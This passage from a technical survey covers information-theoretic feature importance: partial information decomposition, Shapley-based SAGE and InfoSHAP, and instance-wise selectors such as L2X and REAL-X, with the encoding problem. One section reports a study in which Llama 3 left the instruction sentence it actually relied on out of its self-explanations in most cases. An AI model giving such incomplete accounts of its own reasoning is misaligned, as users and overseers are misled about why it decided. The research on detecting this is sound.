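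Another test varied the weights of two inputs and measured the parts with the decision-based measure. Synergy and redundancy both peaked when the inputs had equal weight, even when the target was just their sum plus noise. The amount of redundancy depends partly on the measure. For the sum of two independent coin flips, the decision-based measure gives half a bit of redundancy, but the equations also allow zero.

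PIDF, short for partial information decomposition of features, gives each feature three numbers. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, report a feature's mutual information with the target alongside two scores:

synergy = max over S of I(Xi;Y|S) − I(Xi;Y)

redundancy = max over S of I(Xi;Y|S) − I(Xi;Y|all other features)

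where S can be any set of the other features, including the empty set. Westphal and colleagues illustrate the scores with an exclusive-or problem in which one input has a duplicate. Given all the other features, the duplicated input adds nothing, so a score based on that comparison alone would miss its role. PIDF gives it 0 bits of mutual information, 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy. A reader can see that the input matters in combination and that a substitute exists. The scores do not divide up a total, however: all three features in this problem receive 1 bit of synergy, although together they carry only 1 bit.

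Hi-Fi (high-order effects in feature importance) also searches for the sets that make a feature most and least informative:

unique = min over S of I(Xi;Y|S)

redundancy = I(Xi;Y) − unique

synergy = max over S of I(Xi;Y|S) − I(Xi;Y)

Hi-Fi treats duplicates differently from PIDF. In the exclusive-or problem with one input duplicated, that input carries no information about the output on its own, so Hi-Fi gives it zero redundancy and does not detect the duplicate.

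In *Information-theoretic quantification of high-order feature effects in classification problems*, Lazic, Barà and colleagues (2026) combine Hi-Fi with estimates based on each sample's ten nearest neighbours. Their algorithm adds features to S one at a time and stops when the change is no larger than shuffled data would produce. They tested it on simulated classes with known answers, using 1,000 samples per class and 100 repetitions. In one test, two features had a correlation of +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, and each feature alone had the same distribution in both classes. The method correctly found only synergy. When two features had a correlation of 0.99 and shifted together between classes, it found only redundancy. In another test with more complex interactions, reducing the sample from 1,000 to 300 lowered the estimated synergy.

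Lazic and colleagues then analysed the activity of 50 genes in 572 breast cancer samples from four subtypes. Most of the ten genes with known links to breast cancer scored highly, and most of their contribution was redundancy. Synergy was small, but this is weak evidence that the genes do not interact, because the smallest subtype had 49 samples and the method underestimates synergy in small datasets. A classifier using the method's gene ranking reached higher accuracy with fewer genes than one using mRMR's.

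Lazic and colleagues present Hi-Fi as a way to avoid the debate over how to define redundancy, but Van Santen and colleagues show that, for two features, Hi-Fi is equivalent to choosing the smallest redundancy and synergy that the equations allow. Hi-Fi therefore assigns zero to both in Griffith and Ho's example with a common bit and an exclusive-or.

The *MCIR* ratio measures information about the model output rather than the target. It divides what a feature adds to its neighbours, a small group of strongly related features, by what the feature and its neighbours carry together. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a feature with an exact copy among its neighbours scores 0. *MCIR* describes the numerator as unique information, but in Williams and Beer's terms it also includes synergy. The choice of neighbours can also hide synergy, because the two inputs of an exclusive-or are independent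 and a search for strongly related features may not pair them.

The researchers tested MCIR on datasets including artificial data with controlled redundancy, smartphone movement data, image features and Norwegian electricity demand. Its advantage over other scores was clearest when they added near-duplicate features. Comparisons on real data were mixed.

### Should redundant information count?

If a dataset contains two copies of a useful feature, conditional mutual information and MCIR give both copies a score of zero. These scores help someone decide whether they can drop one column, but Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) argue in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* that they do not suit scientists who want to learn about relationships in the data. A gene linked to a disease does not become less interesting because the dataset contains another gene with the same activity pattern. They propose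 that adding a redundant feature should leave existing features' scores unchanged, and that exact duplicates should receive equal scores.

Marginal contribution importance, which Catav and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores a feature by the most it adds to any set of the other features. With an optimal model and log loss, this is the maximum of I(Xi;Y|S) over all such sets S, so each of two copies of Y scores 1 bit. Hi-Fi's three parts add up to the same maximum, as do PIDF's mutual information and synergy. Calculating marginal contribution importance exactly requires a model for every subset of features. Janssen and colleagues also criticise it for sometimes giving a positive score to features unrelated to the target.

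Their alternative, UMFI, first transforms the other features to remove their dependence on Xi. It then measures what Xi adds to the transformed features R:

UMFI = I(Xi,R;Y) − I(R;Y)

For two copies of Y, nothing informative remains in R, so each copy again scores 1 bit.

The two methods give X2 different scores in the noise-cancelling example. X2 adds half a bit to X1, so its marginal contribution importance is 0.5. UMFI can use linear regression to remove X2's influence from X1, which leaves X1 + X2 = Y. X2 adds nothing to that, so it scores zero. This fits another of Janssen and colleagues' requirements, that a feature should have a positive score only if a causal path connects it to the target or the two share a common cause. They prove that UMFI can meet all their requirements for normally distributed data, provided that the statistical dependencies reflect the causal structure.

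Westphal and colleagues object to letting duplicated features keep their full scores. Suppose three features are equally informative and two are identical. Under Janssen and colleagues' requirements, all three receive the same score, so a reader cannot tell that one of the identical features is dispensable. A separate redundancy score, as in PIDF, shows this without reducing the importance of either copy.

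### Three or more features

With more features, the information divides into many more parts. One part, for example, is what someone can learn either from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 together. Van Santen and colleagues count 18 parts for three features, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, but mutual information supplies only 7, 15 and 31 equations for determining their sizes. Six features have more than 7.8 million parts.

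In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) prove that the decision-based measure cannot be extended to a non-negative decomposition of this kind. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) restates a simple counterexample. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips, let X3 be their exclusive-or, and let the target consist of all three values. The total information is 2 bits, because any two values determine the third.

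X1 carries 1 bit about this target. It shares none of that bit with X2 or X3 individually, because any two of the features are independent. But X2 and X3 together determine X1, so the bit belongs to the part available either from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 together. By the same reasoning, X2 and X3 each contribute 1 bit to a different part, and the three parts add up to 3 bits, which is more than the total information about the target. The argument assumes that independent features carry no redundant information about a target made up of those features. Williams and Beer's original measure does not satisfy this assumption.

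*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-feature systems that, under a standard set of assumptions, have identical parts but different totals. No formula for adding the parts can give both totals, so changing the formula would not solve the problem in general.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no measure of redundancy can meet three natural requirements at once. The first is that no part of the decomposition is negative. The second is that relabelling a variable's values without losing information changes nothing. The third is that, if the target has two components, the information about both equals the information about one plus the information about the other given the first, as in the ordinary chain rule.

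Despite these results, one feature can still be compared with all the others combined. Rauh and colleagues note that the decision-based quantities still have a clear meaning in that case, and Wollstadt and colleagues use the same approach when they treat the selected features as a single unit. But the outcome depends on the redundancy measure. If an analyst sets redundancy to its largest allowed value, a feature has no unique information whenever the others combined are at least as informative about the target. Van Santen and colleagues cite a study of psychological symptoms that used this rule and found zero or near-zero unique information for every connection.

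## Dividing information among features with Shapley values

With more than a few features, partial information decomposition produces too many parts to interpret, and researchers disagree about how to measure them. The Shapley value instead gives each feature a single number. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 to divide a payoff that players earn together. Here the players are features, and the payoff can be the information they carry about the target. The features' Shapley values always add up to the total payoff.

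### The Shapley value and its axioms

A game assigns a worth v(S) to every set S of players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the worth rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For d players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other players, and the first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i.

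The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to sum to the worth of all players together, minus the worth of the empty set. Symmetry requires that two players who add the same amount to every set of other players receive the same value. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player who never adds anything. Linearity requires that if one game is a weighted sum of others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

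To divide information, let v(S) = I(X_S;Y), where X_S stands for the features in S. When feature i joins S, the worth rises by I(Xi;Y|X_S). The Shapley value is therefore an average of conditional mutual informations and is never negative. The noise-cancelling example has only two orders:

| Order | Bits for X1 | Bits for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 joins first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2 joins first | 1 | 0 |
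| Average (Shapley value) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the two features are identical copies of Y, the first one added contributes the full bit and the second contributes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each copy a Shapley value of 0.5 bit, although removing either one would lose no information. The two inputs of an exclusive-or also get 0.5 bit each, because the first one added contributes nothing and the second contributes the full bit, but removing either input would lose all the information. For two features, the Shapley value equals a feature's unique information plus half the redundancy and half the synergy, so it cannot distinguish features that can replace each other from features that are informative only together.

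### SAGE

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies the Shapley value to the performance of a trained model. Its method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), defines the worth of a set of features as how much they reduce the model's average loss, compared with always giving the average prediction. For an optimal classifier and log loss, this worth is I(X_S;Y), and the SAGE values are the Shapley values above.

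Simpler scores look at only a few of the possible sets. Feature ablation retrains the model without one feature at a time, so it gives zero to both copies of Y. Training a model on each feature alone gives zero to both inputs of an exclusive-or. SAGE takes all sets into account, but their number doubles with each added feature, so it has to estimate the average:

1. Draw a record and a random order of the features, and start from the average prediction.
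2. Reveal the features one at a time, filling in the hidden ones with values from other records.
3. Give each feature the resulting fall in loss.
4. Repeat with new records and orders, and average the results.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, so the user can calculate confidence intervals and decide when to stop. SAGE needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging separate explanations of individual cases.

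Covert and colleagues tested whether adding up the scores of a set of features gives a good estimate of the set's predictive power. On five datasets, they retrained models on thousands of random feature sets and correlated each model's performance with the total score of its features. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and the second highest on the other two, but it never beat permutation tests by more than 0.003. Feature ablation did much worse where many features could replace one another, with a correlation of −0.45 on images of handwritten digits. No method's correlation exceeded 0.49 on those images, so the total score was a poor guide to how well a set of pixels could predict the digit.

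SAGE can also help find faults in data. When the researchers shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing records, the month's score fell sharply.

### The two removal rules

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so an explanation method that withholds some features has to fill in their values. The conditional removal rule averages the model's outputs over values that are consistent with the known features, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The marginal rule averages over values taken from randomly chosen records, regardless of the known features.

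In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues prove that only the conditional rule is consistent with the probabilities in the data. If a model gives the exact probabilities of Y given all the features, averaging its output under this rule gives the exact probabilities given any subset of them. Their link between log loss and mutual information therefore requires both the conditional rule and an optimal model. The marginal rule gives the same answer if the features are independent of each other.

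The noise-cancelling example shows what happens when either condition fails. One optimal model predicts the sign of X1 + X2 with certainty. When only X2 = +1 is known, the marginal rule draws X1 from all records. The sum is then positive three times out of four, so the averaged prediction gives Y = +1 a probability of 75%, although the true probability is 50%. This overconfidence raises the average loss from 1 bit to 1.21 bits, so the worth of X2 alone is −0.21 instead of 0.

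The marginal rule also creates inputs that never occur, such as X1 = +2 with X2 = +1. A second optimal model might output 50% for these inputs and match the first on all other inputs. A third model, which is not optimal, ignores X2 and makes the best prediction from X1. The table gives the Shapley values in bits.

| Model | Removal rule | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either optimal model | Conditional | 0.75 | 0.25 |
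| Optimal, uses the sign of X1 + X2 | Marginal | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Optimal, answers 50% for impossible inputs | Marginal | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Ignores X2 | Conditional | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Ignores X2 | Marginal | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the marginal rule, a score measures how the model's calculation responds to a feature, including on impossible inputs. A feature that the model never uses scores zero. Covert and colleagues point out that race could therefore score zero in a model that relies on postcode, even if the two are correlated. Their experiments used the marginal rule, so the scores they report do not exactly divide mutual information among the features.

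If the model is not optimal, the conditional rule mixes information with prediction error. The worth of S is I(X_S;Y) minus any increase in the model's excess loss. Excess loss is the gap between the model's log loss and the lowest possible loss for the same features. When X2 = +1, the model that ignores X2 gives an averaged probability of 25% instead of 50%, so X2 has a negative score.

An analyst can measure how much information features carry about the model's output even if the model is not optimal. Using the conditional rule and comparing the partial predictions with the model's full predictions gives the exact mutual information between the features and an outcome drawn from the model's predicted probabilities.

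In practice, nobody knows the conditional distributions exactly. Covert and colleagues describe several approximations, such as training a separate model for each set of features, or training one model to reproduce the original model's predictions from incomplete inputs. Both match the conditional rule only if training finds the optimal model. Researchers disagree about which removal rule an explanation should use.

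### Explaining uncertainty

Someone may also want to know why a model is unsure about a particular case. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X and Z, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The target is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best point prediction is X, so Z gets a Shapley value of zero for that prediction, even though Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

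To include such features, they use games based on the entropy of the target in a single case. In one of them, the worth of a set of features is

v(S,x) = −H(Y | X_S = x_S)

and the Shapley values sum to H(Y) − H(Y|x), the reduction in uncertainty for that case. In the noise-cancelling example, X1 receives the full bit when it is +2 or −2. When X1 is 0, both features are needed and each receives half a bit. Averaging over all cases gives the global values of 0.75 and 0.25.

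Another game defines the worth of S as the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target's probabilities given all the features and those given only S. For both games, Watson and colleagues prove that adding a feature to S leaves the worth unchanged in every possible case exactly when the feature and the target are independent given S. For ordinary Shapley values of a prediction, independence implies zero contribution, but the converse does not hold.

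A zero in a single case is weaker evidence. Suppose a feature raises the probability of an outcome from 40% to 60%. The entropy is 0.97 bit before and after, so the feature's contribution in the entropy game is zero. Exact cancellations like this are rare among possible distributions, but Watson and colleagues warn that near-cancellations may be common in finite samples. They also concede that averaging over many sets makes a Shapley value harder to interpret than a single contribution.

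Their experiments use a different game, because the entropy given only some of the features is hard to calculate. The worth of S is the average entropy of the full prediction, over cases that share the known values:

v*(S,x) = E[H(Y|X) | X_S = x_S]

These Shapley values sum to the difference between the uncertainty of this case and that of an average case. In the noise-cancelling example, both features always receive zero, because a model with both features is certain in every case. The theorem about conditional independence does not cover this game, so the experiments do not test it.

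In the main simulation, five of ten features determined the mean of the target and the other five determined its spread. Watson and colleagues trained one model for the mean and one for the logarithm of the variance, using 2,000 records. In the model for the mean, 90% of the Shapley values lay between −4.59 and 4.13 for one feature that affected the mean, and between −0.15 and 0.07 for one that affected only the spread. The model for the spread showed the opposite pattern, with Shapley values near zero for the features that affected only the mean. The intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.4% of the Shapley values for new cases, close to the intended 90%.

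They then used 5,000 records, deleted some of the data, and ranked the features by the size of their contribution to the spread. With half of all values missing, the ranking scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it perfectly separates relevant from irrelevant features. In another test, they added noise to one feature in each of four real datasets. The altered features received large positive or negative scores, which identified them as the source of the added uncertainty.

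### Uncertainty about several outputs

Many models predict several quantities at once, such as the temperature for each hour of the next day. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend the method, which they call InfoSHAP, to such predictions. Applying InfoSHAP to each output separately misses features that affect only the dependence between outputs.

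For example, suppose a feature shows whether two coins are separate or glued together so that they land the same way up. Half of all pairs are glued. Each coin has 1 bit of entropy either way, so the feature's score for each coin is zero. Together, the coins have 1 bit of entropy if glued and 2 bits if separate, for an average of 1.5 bits.

The hierarchy has three levels. The marginal game explains the entropy of each output separately, the sequential game explains the entropy that remains in an output once the earlier outputs are known, and the joint game explains the entropy of all outputs together. For a glued pair, the feature's marginal scores are both 0, its sequential scores are 0 and −0.5, and its joint score is −0.5.

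Koenen and colleagues prove that the sequential scores always sum to the joint score, because of the chain rule for entropy. Subtracting the joint score from the sum of the marginal scores gives a feature's effect on total correlation, a measure of the dependence among the outputs:

TC(Y) = Σ H(Yt) − H(Y1, …, YT)

The difference for the glued coins is +0.5 bits, so the feature accounts for more dependence than average. The sequential scores depend on the order of the outputs, so the method suits outputs with a natural order, such as forecasts.

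In a test of the method on a simulated forecast with four features and four outputs, one feature affected only the mean forecast and received zero at every level. Another affected only the correlations. Its marginal scores were zero, but it had the largest negative effect in the sequential game.

They also trained a model to forecast bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. Whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the uncertainty for the whole day. Humidity and temperature at 6 a.m. showed the reverse pattern. On one weekend day, the morning temperature reduced the overall uncertainty while increasing the dependence between blocks.

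A further test compared two electricity forecasting models of similar accuracy. DeepAR, which was trained on the data, had a mean absolute error of 0.127, and Chronos, a pretrained model used without further training, had 0.130. Effects on the dependence between outputs made up a much larger share of the scores for Chronos than for DeepAR. But two ways of estimating entropy gave substantially different estimates of that share, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

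### Are the axioms right for relevance?

Efficiency makes a feature's importance depend on how many substitutes the dataset contains. Suppose income carries 0.3 bit about repayment, payment history carries 0.2 bit, and together they carry 0.5 bit, so income ranks first. If someone adds a second column with the same incomes in another currency, each income column receives 0.15 bit and payment history ranks first. A lender who used this ranking to keep only one column would then keep the less informative feature.

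Symmetry requires only that the two income columns have equal scores. They could both receive 0.3 bit, the amount each carries alone, or 0, the amount lost by removing either one. Efficiency rules out both options because the scores must sum to the total.

Symmetry can also hide which features a model uses. If a model uses the dollar column but not the euro column, SAGE with the conditional rule still gives them equal scores. The marginal rule gives the unused column a score of zero.

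Shapley values can also favour a dispensable feature over a necessary one. Suppose X1 is an exact copy of Y, and X2 is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. X2 adds nothing once X1 is known, but it carries 0.53 bit about Y on its own, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.27 bit. In the noise-cancelling example, X2 receives 0.25 bit, although no model can predict Y with certainty without it.

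According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen used counterexamples to show that the Shapley axioms alone do not make the scores suitable for choosing a subset of features. The definition of a set's worth also has to match the purpose of the selection. In SAGE's test on handwritten digits, its scores were best for choosing which pixels to keep, but models trained on single pixels were better for choosing which to drop.

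Defenders of Shapley values reply that different definitions of worth suit different questions. Koenen and colleagues make this point about explaining predictions and explaining uncertainty. Covert and colleagues argue that no single definition is right for every explanation, because one user may want to know about the target and another about the model.

This reply explains why two Shapley scores for the same feature can differ, but it does not resolve the examples above, where the worth of a set is always its mutual information with the target and the problem comes from averaging over sets. The average is suited to dividing a model's total predictive power among its features. Someone deciding whether to delete a column needs to know how much predictive power would be lost without it, and the Shapley value mixes that loss with the column's contributions to every smaller set.

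## Choosing the most informative features for a single prediction

A Shapley explanation gives every feature a number, so it is long when a film review has 200 words or an image has 784 pixels. Instance-wise feature selection instead picks a small set of features for each input, chosen to carry as much information as possible about the prediction. The set can differ between inputs. In the noise-cancelling example, X1 is enough by itself when it is +2 or −2, but both features are needed when X1 is 0.

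Searching through all possible sets of features for every input would take too long. Several methods instead train a selector, a neural network that receives the whole input and picks which features to pass to a second network, the predictor. The predictor predicts the outcome from those features alone. A selection appears better when these predictions are more accurate.

### How L2X works

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which uses mutual information as its objective. The user decides how many features, k, each explanation should contain, and training searches for the selector that maximises

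I(X_S;Y)

Here S is the set of k features the selector picks for a given input, and X_S stands for their values. Y is an outcome drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, so L2X explains the model's output rather than the target.

The objective has an interpretation in terms of codes. Suppose someone sees only X_S and has to receive Y as a message. The shortest code spends about log₂(1/p) bits on an outcome of probability p. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each input x, the set S that minimises the expected length of the message:

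Σ p(y|x) log₂(1/p(y|x_S))

The model's probabilities for the full input determine how often each outcome occurs, while the code length depends on the probabilities given only the shown features. In the noise-cancelling example with k = 1, showing X1 is always at least as good as showing X2, and the average message is half a bit long.

Nobody can calculate p(y|x_S) exactly for a complex model, so the predictor learns to approximate it with probabilities q(y|x_S). As with any log loss, errors in these probabilities can only make the result worse, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

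I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average log q(Y|X_S)

H(Y) is fixed, so L2X trains the selector and the predictor together to raise the average on the right.

Training a separate predictor for each set of features is infeasible, because a 400-word review has more than 10¹⁹ possible sets of ten words. L2X instead uses one network for all of them. The network always takes a full-length input, with zeros in place of the features that the selector left out.

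The remaining difficulty is that a feature is either in the set or not, whereas training by gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly. L2X therefore uses a smooth approximation of random sampling. The selector gives each feature i a probability pᵢ. L2X adds random noise Gᵢ to the logarithm of pᵢ and calculates

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The experiments used a temperature τ of 0.1, which is low enough that one of the values Cᵢ is usually close to 1 and the others are close to 0. This approximates a random choice of one feature. L2X repeats this k times, keeps the highest value for each feature, and multiplies the input by these values. The same feature can come up twice, so the predictor sometimes receives fewer than k features during training.

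After training, the selector ranks all features in a single pass, and L2X shows the top k. LIME and Kernel SHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values) must evaluate the model thousands of times for each prediction.

### Early results

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial problems, each with ten features, where the relevant features were known. In one problem, the outcome depended on the product of two features, neither of which was informative alone. In another, it depended on the sum of the squares of four features, and in a third on the sum of four different functions of one feature each. In the last, the first feature determined whether the outcome depended on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9.

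The researchers trained a neural network on each problem and compared how highly L2X and five other methods ranked the relevant features in 10,000 cases. L2X did best on the sum of four functions and on the switching problem. It tied for first with SHAP and DeepLIFT (a method for neural networks) on the product. All six methods were nearly perfect on the sum of squares.

They then explained a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X picked ten from each. When the researchers blanked out all other words, the network still gave the same answer for more than 90% of reviews. They also showed the ten words to online workers, whose judgement matched the network's for 84.4% of 500 reviews. In an earlier study, people who read the full reviews had reached 83.3%. For a second network, L2X picked one sentence from each review,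 and the workers' judgement matched the network's in 77.4% of cases.

INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced in the same year, does not fix the number of features. Its selector gives each feature a separate probability of appearing in the explanation, and training maximises

average of [log q(Y|X_S) − λ × number of features shown]

The penalty λ discourages long explanations but allows INVASE to select more features for difficult cases than for easy ones. INVASE also trains a third network on all the features, but only to make training more stable.

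### Passing the answer through the choice of features

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to recognise handwritten digits from one pixel out of 784. It reached 96.0% accuracy, although a single pixel's value gives very little information about which of ten digits an image shows. The selector sees the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and pick a pixel whose position stands for it. The predictor trains alongside the selector and learns this code. Jethani and colleagues call this problem encoding, meaning that the selector's choice of features conveys information about the prediction beyond what the features' values provide.

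The noise-cancelling example allows such a code. The selector can show X1 when Y = +1 and X2 when Y = −1, because X1 and X2 together determine Y. A predictor trained with this selector ignores the features' values and outputs +1 whenever it receives X1 and −1 otherwise, so it recovers the full bit.

The shown values alone provide much less information about Y. In one of four equally likely cases, the selector shows X1 = +2, which establishes that Y = +1. In another it shows X1 = 0, and in the remaining two it shows X2. These last three cases leave both values of Y equally likely. The average loss is therefore 0.75 bit, so the values provide only 0.25 bit of information. A selector that always showed X1 would provide 0.5 bit.

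L2X's coding theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that p(y|x_S) is the same whichever selector picked S. A jointly trained predictor instead learns the probabilities among the cases in which its own selector picked S, and these can be very different from p(y|x_S).

Jethani and colleagues prove two lemmas about joint training with a penalty on the number of features. One applies when the features fully determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes. The best solution then shows at most one feature per input, because the selector can assign a different feature to each class. The selector can also indicate a class by showing no features. In the noise-cancelling example, the best solution shows one feature when Y = +1 and none when Y = −1.

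A similar result holds when the features leave some uncertainty about the class. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and the predictor can associate each subset with a different set of class probabilities. The selector's choice of subset can then encode how confident the prediction should be, again without the predictor using the features' values.

The other lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter. For patients with chest pain, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A selector can show the heart scan for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can infer the patient's group from the type of image, so showing troponin would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. The lemma states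 that the best solution leaves such a feature out whenever each branch uses a different set of features, so a doctor who read these explanations would never learn that the model relies on troponin.

L2X has no penalty, but it has the same two problems if k is small.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues detect encoding by scoring an explanation with a predictor that was not trained on the explainer's selections. Their method, EVAL-X, trains a network on inputs where a coin flip decides whether each feature is shown, so the choice of features carries no information about the outcome. With enough data and flexibility, the network outputs the true probability of the outcome given any subset of features, as the conditional removal rule requires.

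Other checks are less reliable. Chen and colleagues blanked out words and ran the original model, but that model was never trained on such inputs. In the noise-cancelling example, if X2 is +1 and a zero replaces X1, a model that uses the sign of X1 + X2 predicts Y = +1 with certainty, although the true probability is 50%. Training a new model on the selector's explanations avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the new model can learn the code.

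REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. Its predictor learns from inputs with features hidden at random, never from the selector's choices. The selector then looks for a small set of features that lets this predictor predict well. The table compares the methods on handwritten digits. It includes BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains the selector and predictor together, which the researchers added to check that training the predictor separately accounted for the difference in results.

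| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so nearly all of L2X's accuracy came from the code. REAL-X had an advantage in this comparison because its training maximises almost the same score that EVAL-X reports.

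A test with chest X-rays provides more independent evidence. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half of the images showed. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0%, close to chance, under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the regions shown were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank (1.08), followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

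The researchers also tested the lemma about branches on three artificial problems with eleven features, where the sign of X11 determined which of two formulas produced the outcome. REAL-X selected X11 in every case. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the problem, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

### A definition of encoding

The examples so far do not say exactly when a selection counts as encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. An explanation consists of a set of features v and their values a. Let E_v be 1 if the selector picks exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, with more than zero probability, it produces explanations for which

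Y and E_v are dependent given X_v = a

In other words, someone who already knows the selected features' values learns more about Y from the selector's choice of those features. In the noise-cancelling example, X1 = 0 gives Y = +1 a probability of one half, but the selector's choice of X1 reveals that Y is +1.

The definition also covers a form of encoding that people might not notice. Suppose a reviewer writes that their day was terrible and that the film was not great. A selector could classify the review using "not great" but show only "terrible", because that word by itself is a stronger sign of a negative review. A person who sees only "terrible" will correctly guess that the review is negative, even though the word describes the reviewer's day and not the film. Agreement between people and the model, as in L2X's test with online workers, therefore cannot rule out encoding.

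Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. At that score, the shown values predict the outcome as well as the full input does, so the choice of features can't add any information about the outcome. But a selector limited to a few features often can't reach the best score, and then an encoding selector can get a higher EVAL-X score than one that doesn't encode.

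For example, let A, B and C be fair coin flips. If C is heads, Y matches A 90% of the time, and if C is tails, Y matches B 90% of the time. A selector that may show only one flip can use C to choose, showing A when C is heads and B when C is tails. This selector encodes, because A matches Y only 70% of the time overall but 90% of the time when the selector shows it. EVAL-X scores this selector at 0.36 bit, compared with 0.12 bit for always showing A and 0 for always showing C. REAL-X can therefore learn to encode even though its predictor never learns a code. Its selector receives the whole input and can pick the values that point to the right answer.

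To rank explanations correctly, Puli and colleagues measure encoding by the average, over all explanations the selector produces, of

I(E_v;Y | X_v = a)

This amount is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. Their score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score (the average log probability of the outcome) minus α times this amount, where α is a large constant. The table gives the measures, in bits, for four selectors in the noise-cancelling example.

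| What the selector shows | Gain of a jointly trained predictor | Credit under EVAL-X | Amount of encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X1 if Y = +1, X2 if Y = −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| X1 if it is +2 or −2, otherwise X2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 if it is +2 or −2, otherwise both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The selector in the third row encodes because it shows X2 only when X1 is 0, and in those cases X2 equals Y. EVAL-X gives it the same score as the selector that always shows X1. But with α = 20, the value used in the experiments, STRIPE-X scores them −10.5 and −0.5, respectively.

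A selector that does not encode never scores below −H(Y), the score for predicting without any features, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding selector and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks the non-encoding one higher. The required α depends on the pair, so a fixed α may be too small to detect slight encoding. Raising α also magnifies errors in estimating the amount of encoding, which could give a non-encoding selector a poor score.

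The researchers tested the scores on images with four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, dog or cat. The threshold −H(Y) was −0.69 nats. EVAL-X gave two encoding selectors a score of −0.41, higher than the −0.61 it gave a selector that always showed the same patch. STRIPE-X lowered the encoding selectors' scores to −1.30 and −0.87 and left the other selector's score at −0.61. They also trained REAL-X to show a single patch, and for every image it showed the animal picture that set the label and hid the colour patch.

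### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations from Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They wrote short reviews that used one adjective to describe the writer's day and another to describe the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives, so that the first one described the film. They asked the model to judge the film review and list every word it had based its judgement on.

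In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and the model listed only "hollow" in its explanation. When the researchers added the sentence about reversing the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". The model must have used the added sentence to choose the adjective, but it left it out of the explanation. It made such omissions in more than 70% of cases. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69.

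Someone relying on these explanations would conclude that only the adjective matters. The experiment used one older model and one artificial type of review, so it does not show how often current language models do this.

### Selection without leakage

STRIPE-X detects encoding after a selector has learned it. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, look for selectors that cannot encode at all. They require that the choice of features reveal nothing about the outcome or the hidden features beyond what the shown values reveal. This is stricter than the definition by Puli and colleagues because it also forbids revealing a hidden value that is irrelevant to the outcome.

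Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector meets this requirement exactly when the probability of showing a set of features depends only on the values in that set. Changing a hidden value must not change that probability. The selector that shows X1 when Y = +1 fails, because with X1 = 0, changing X2 from +1 to −1 changes Y and therefore the choice.

Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition by revealing features in stages:

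1. Start with every feature hidden.
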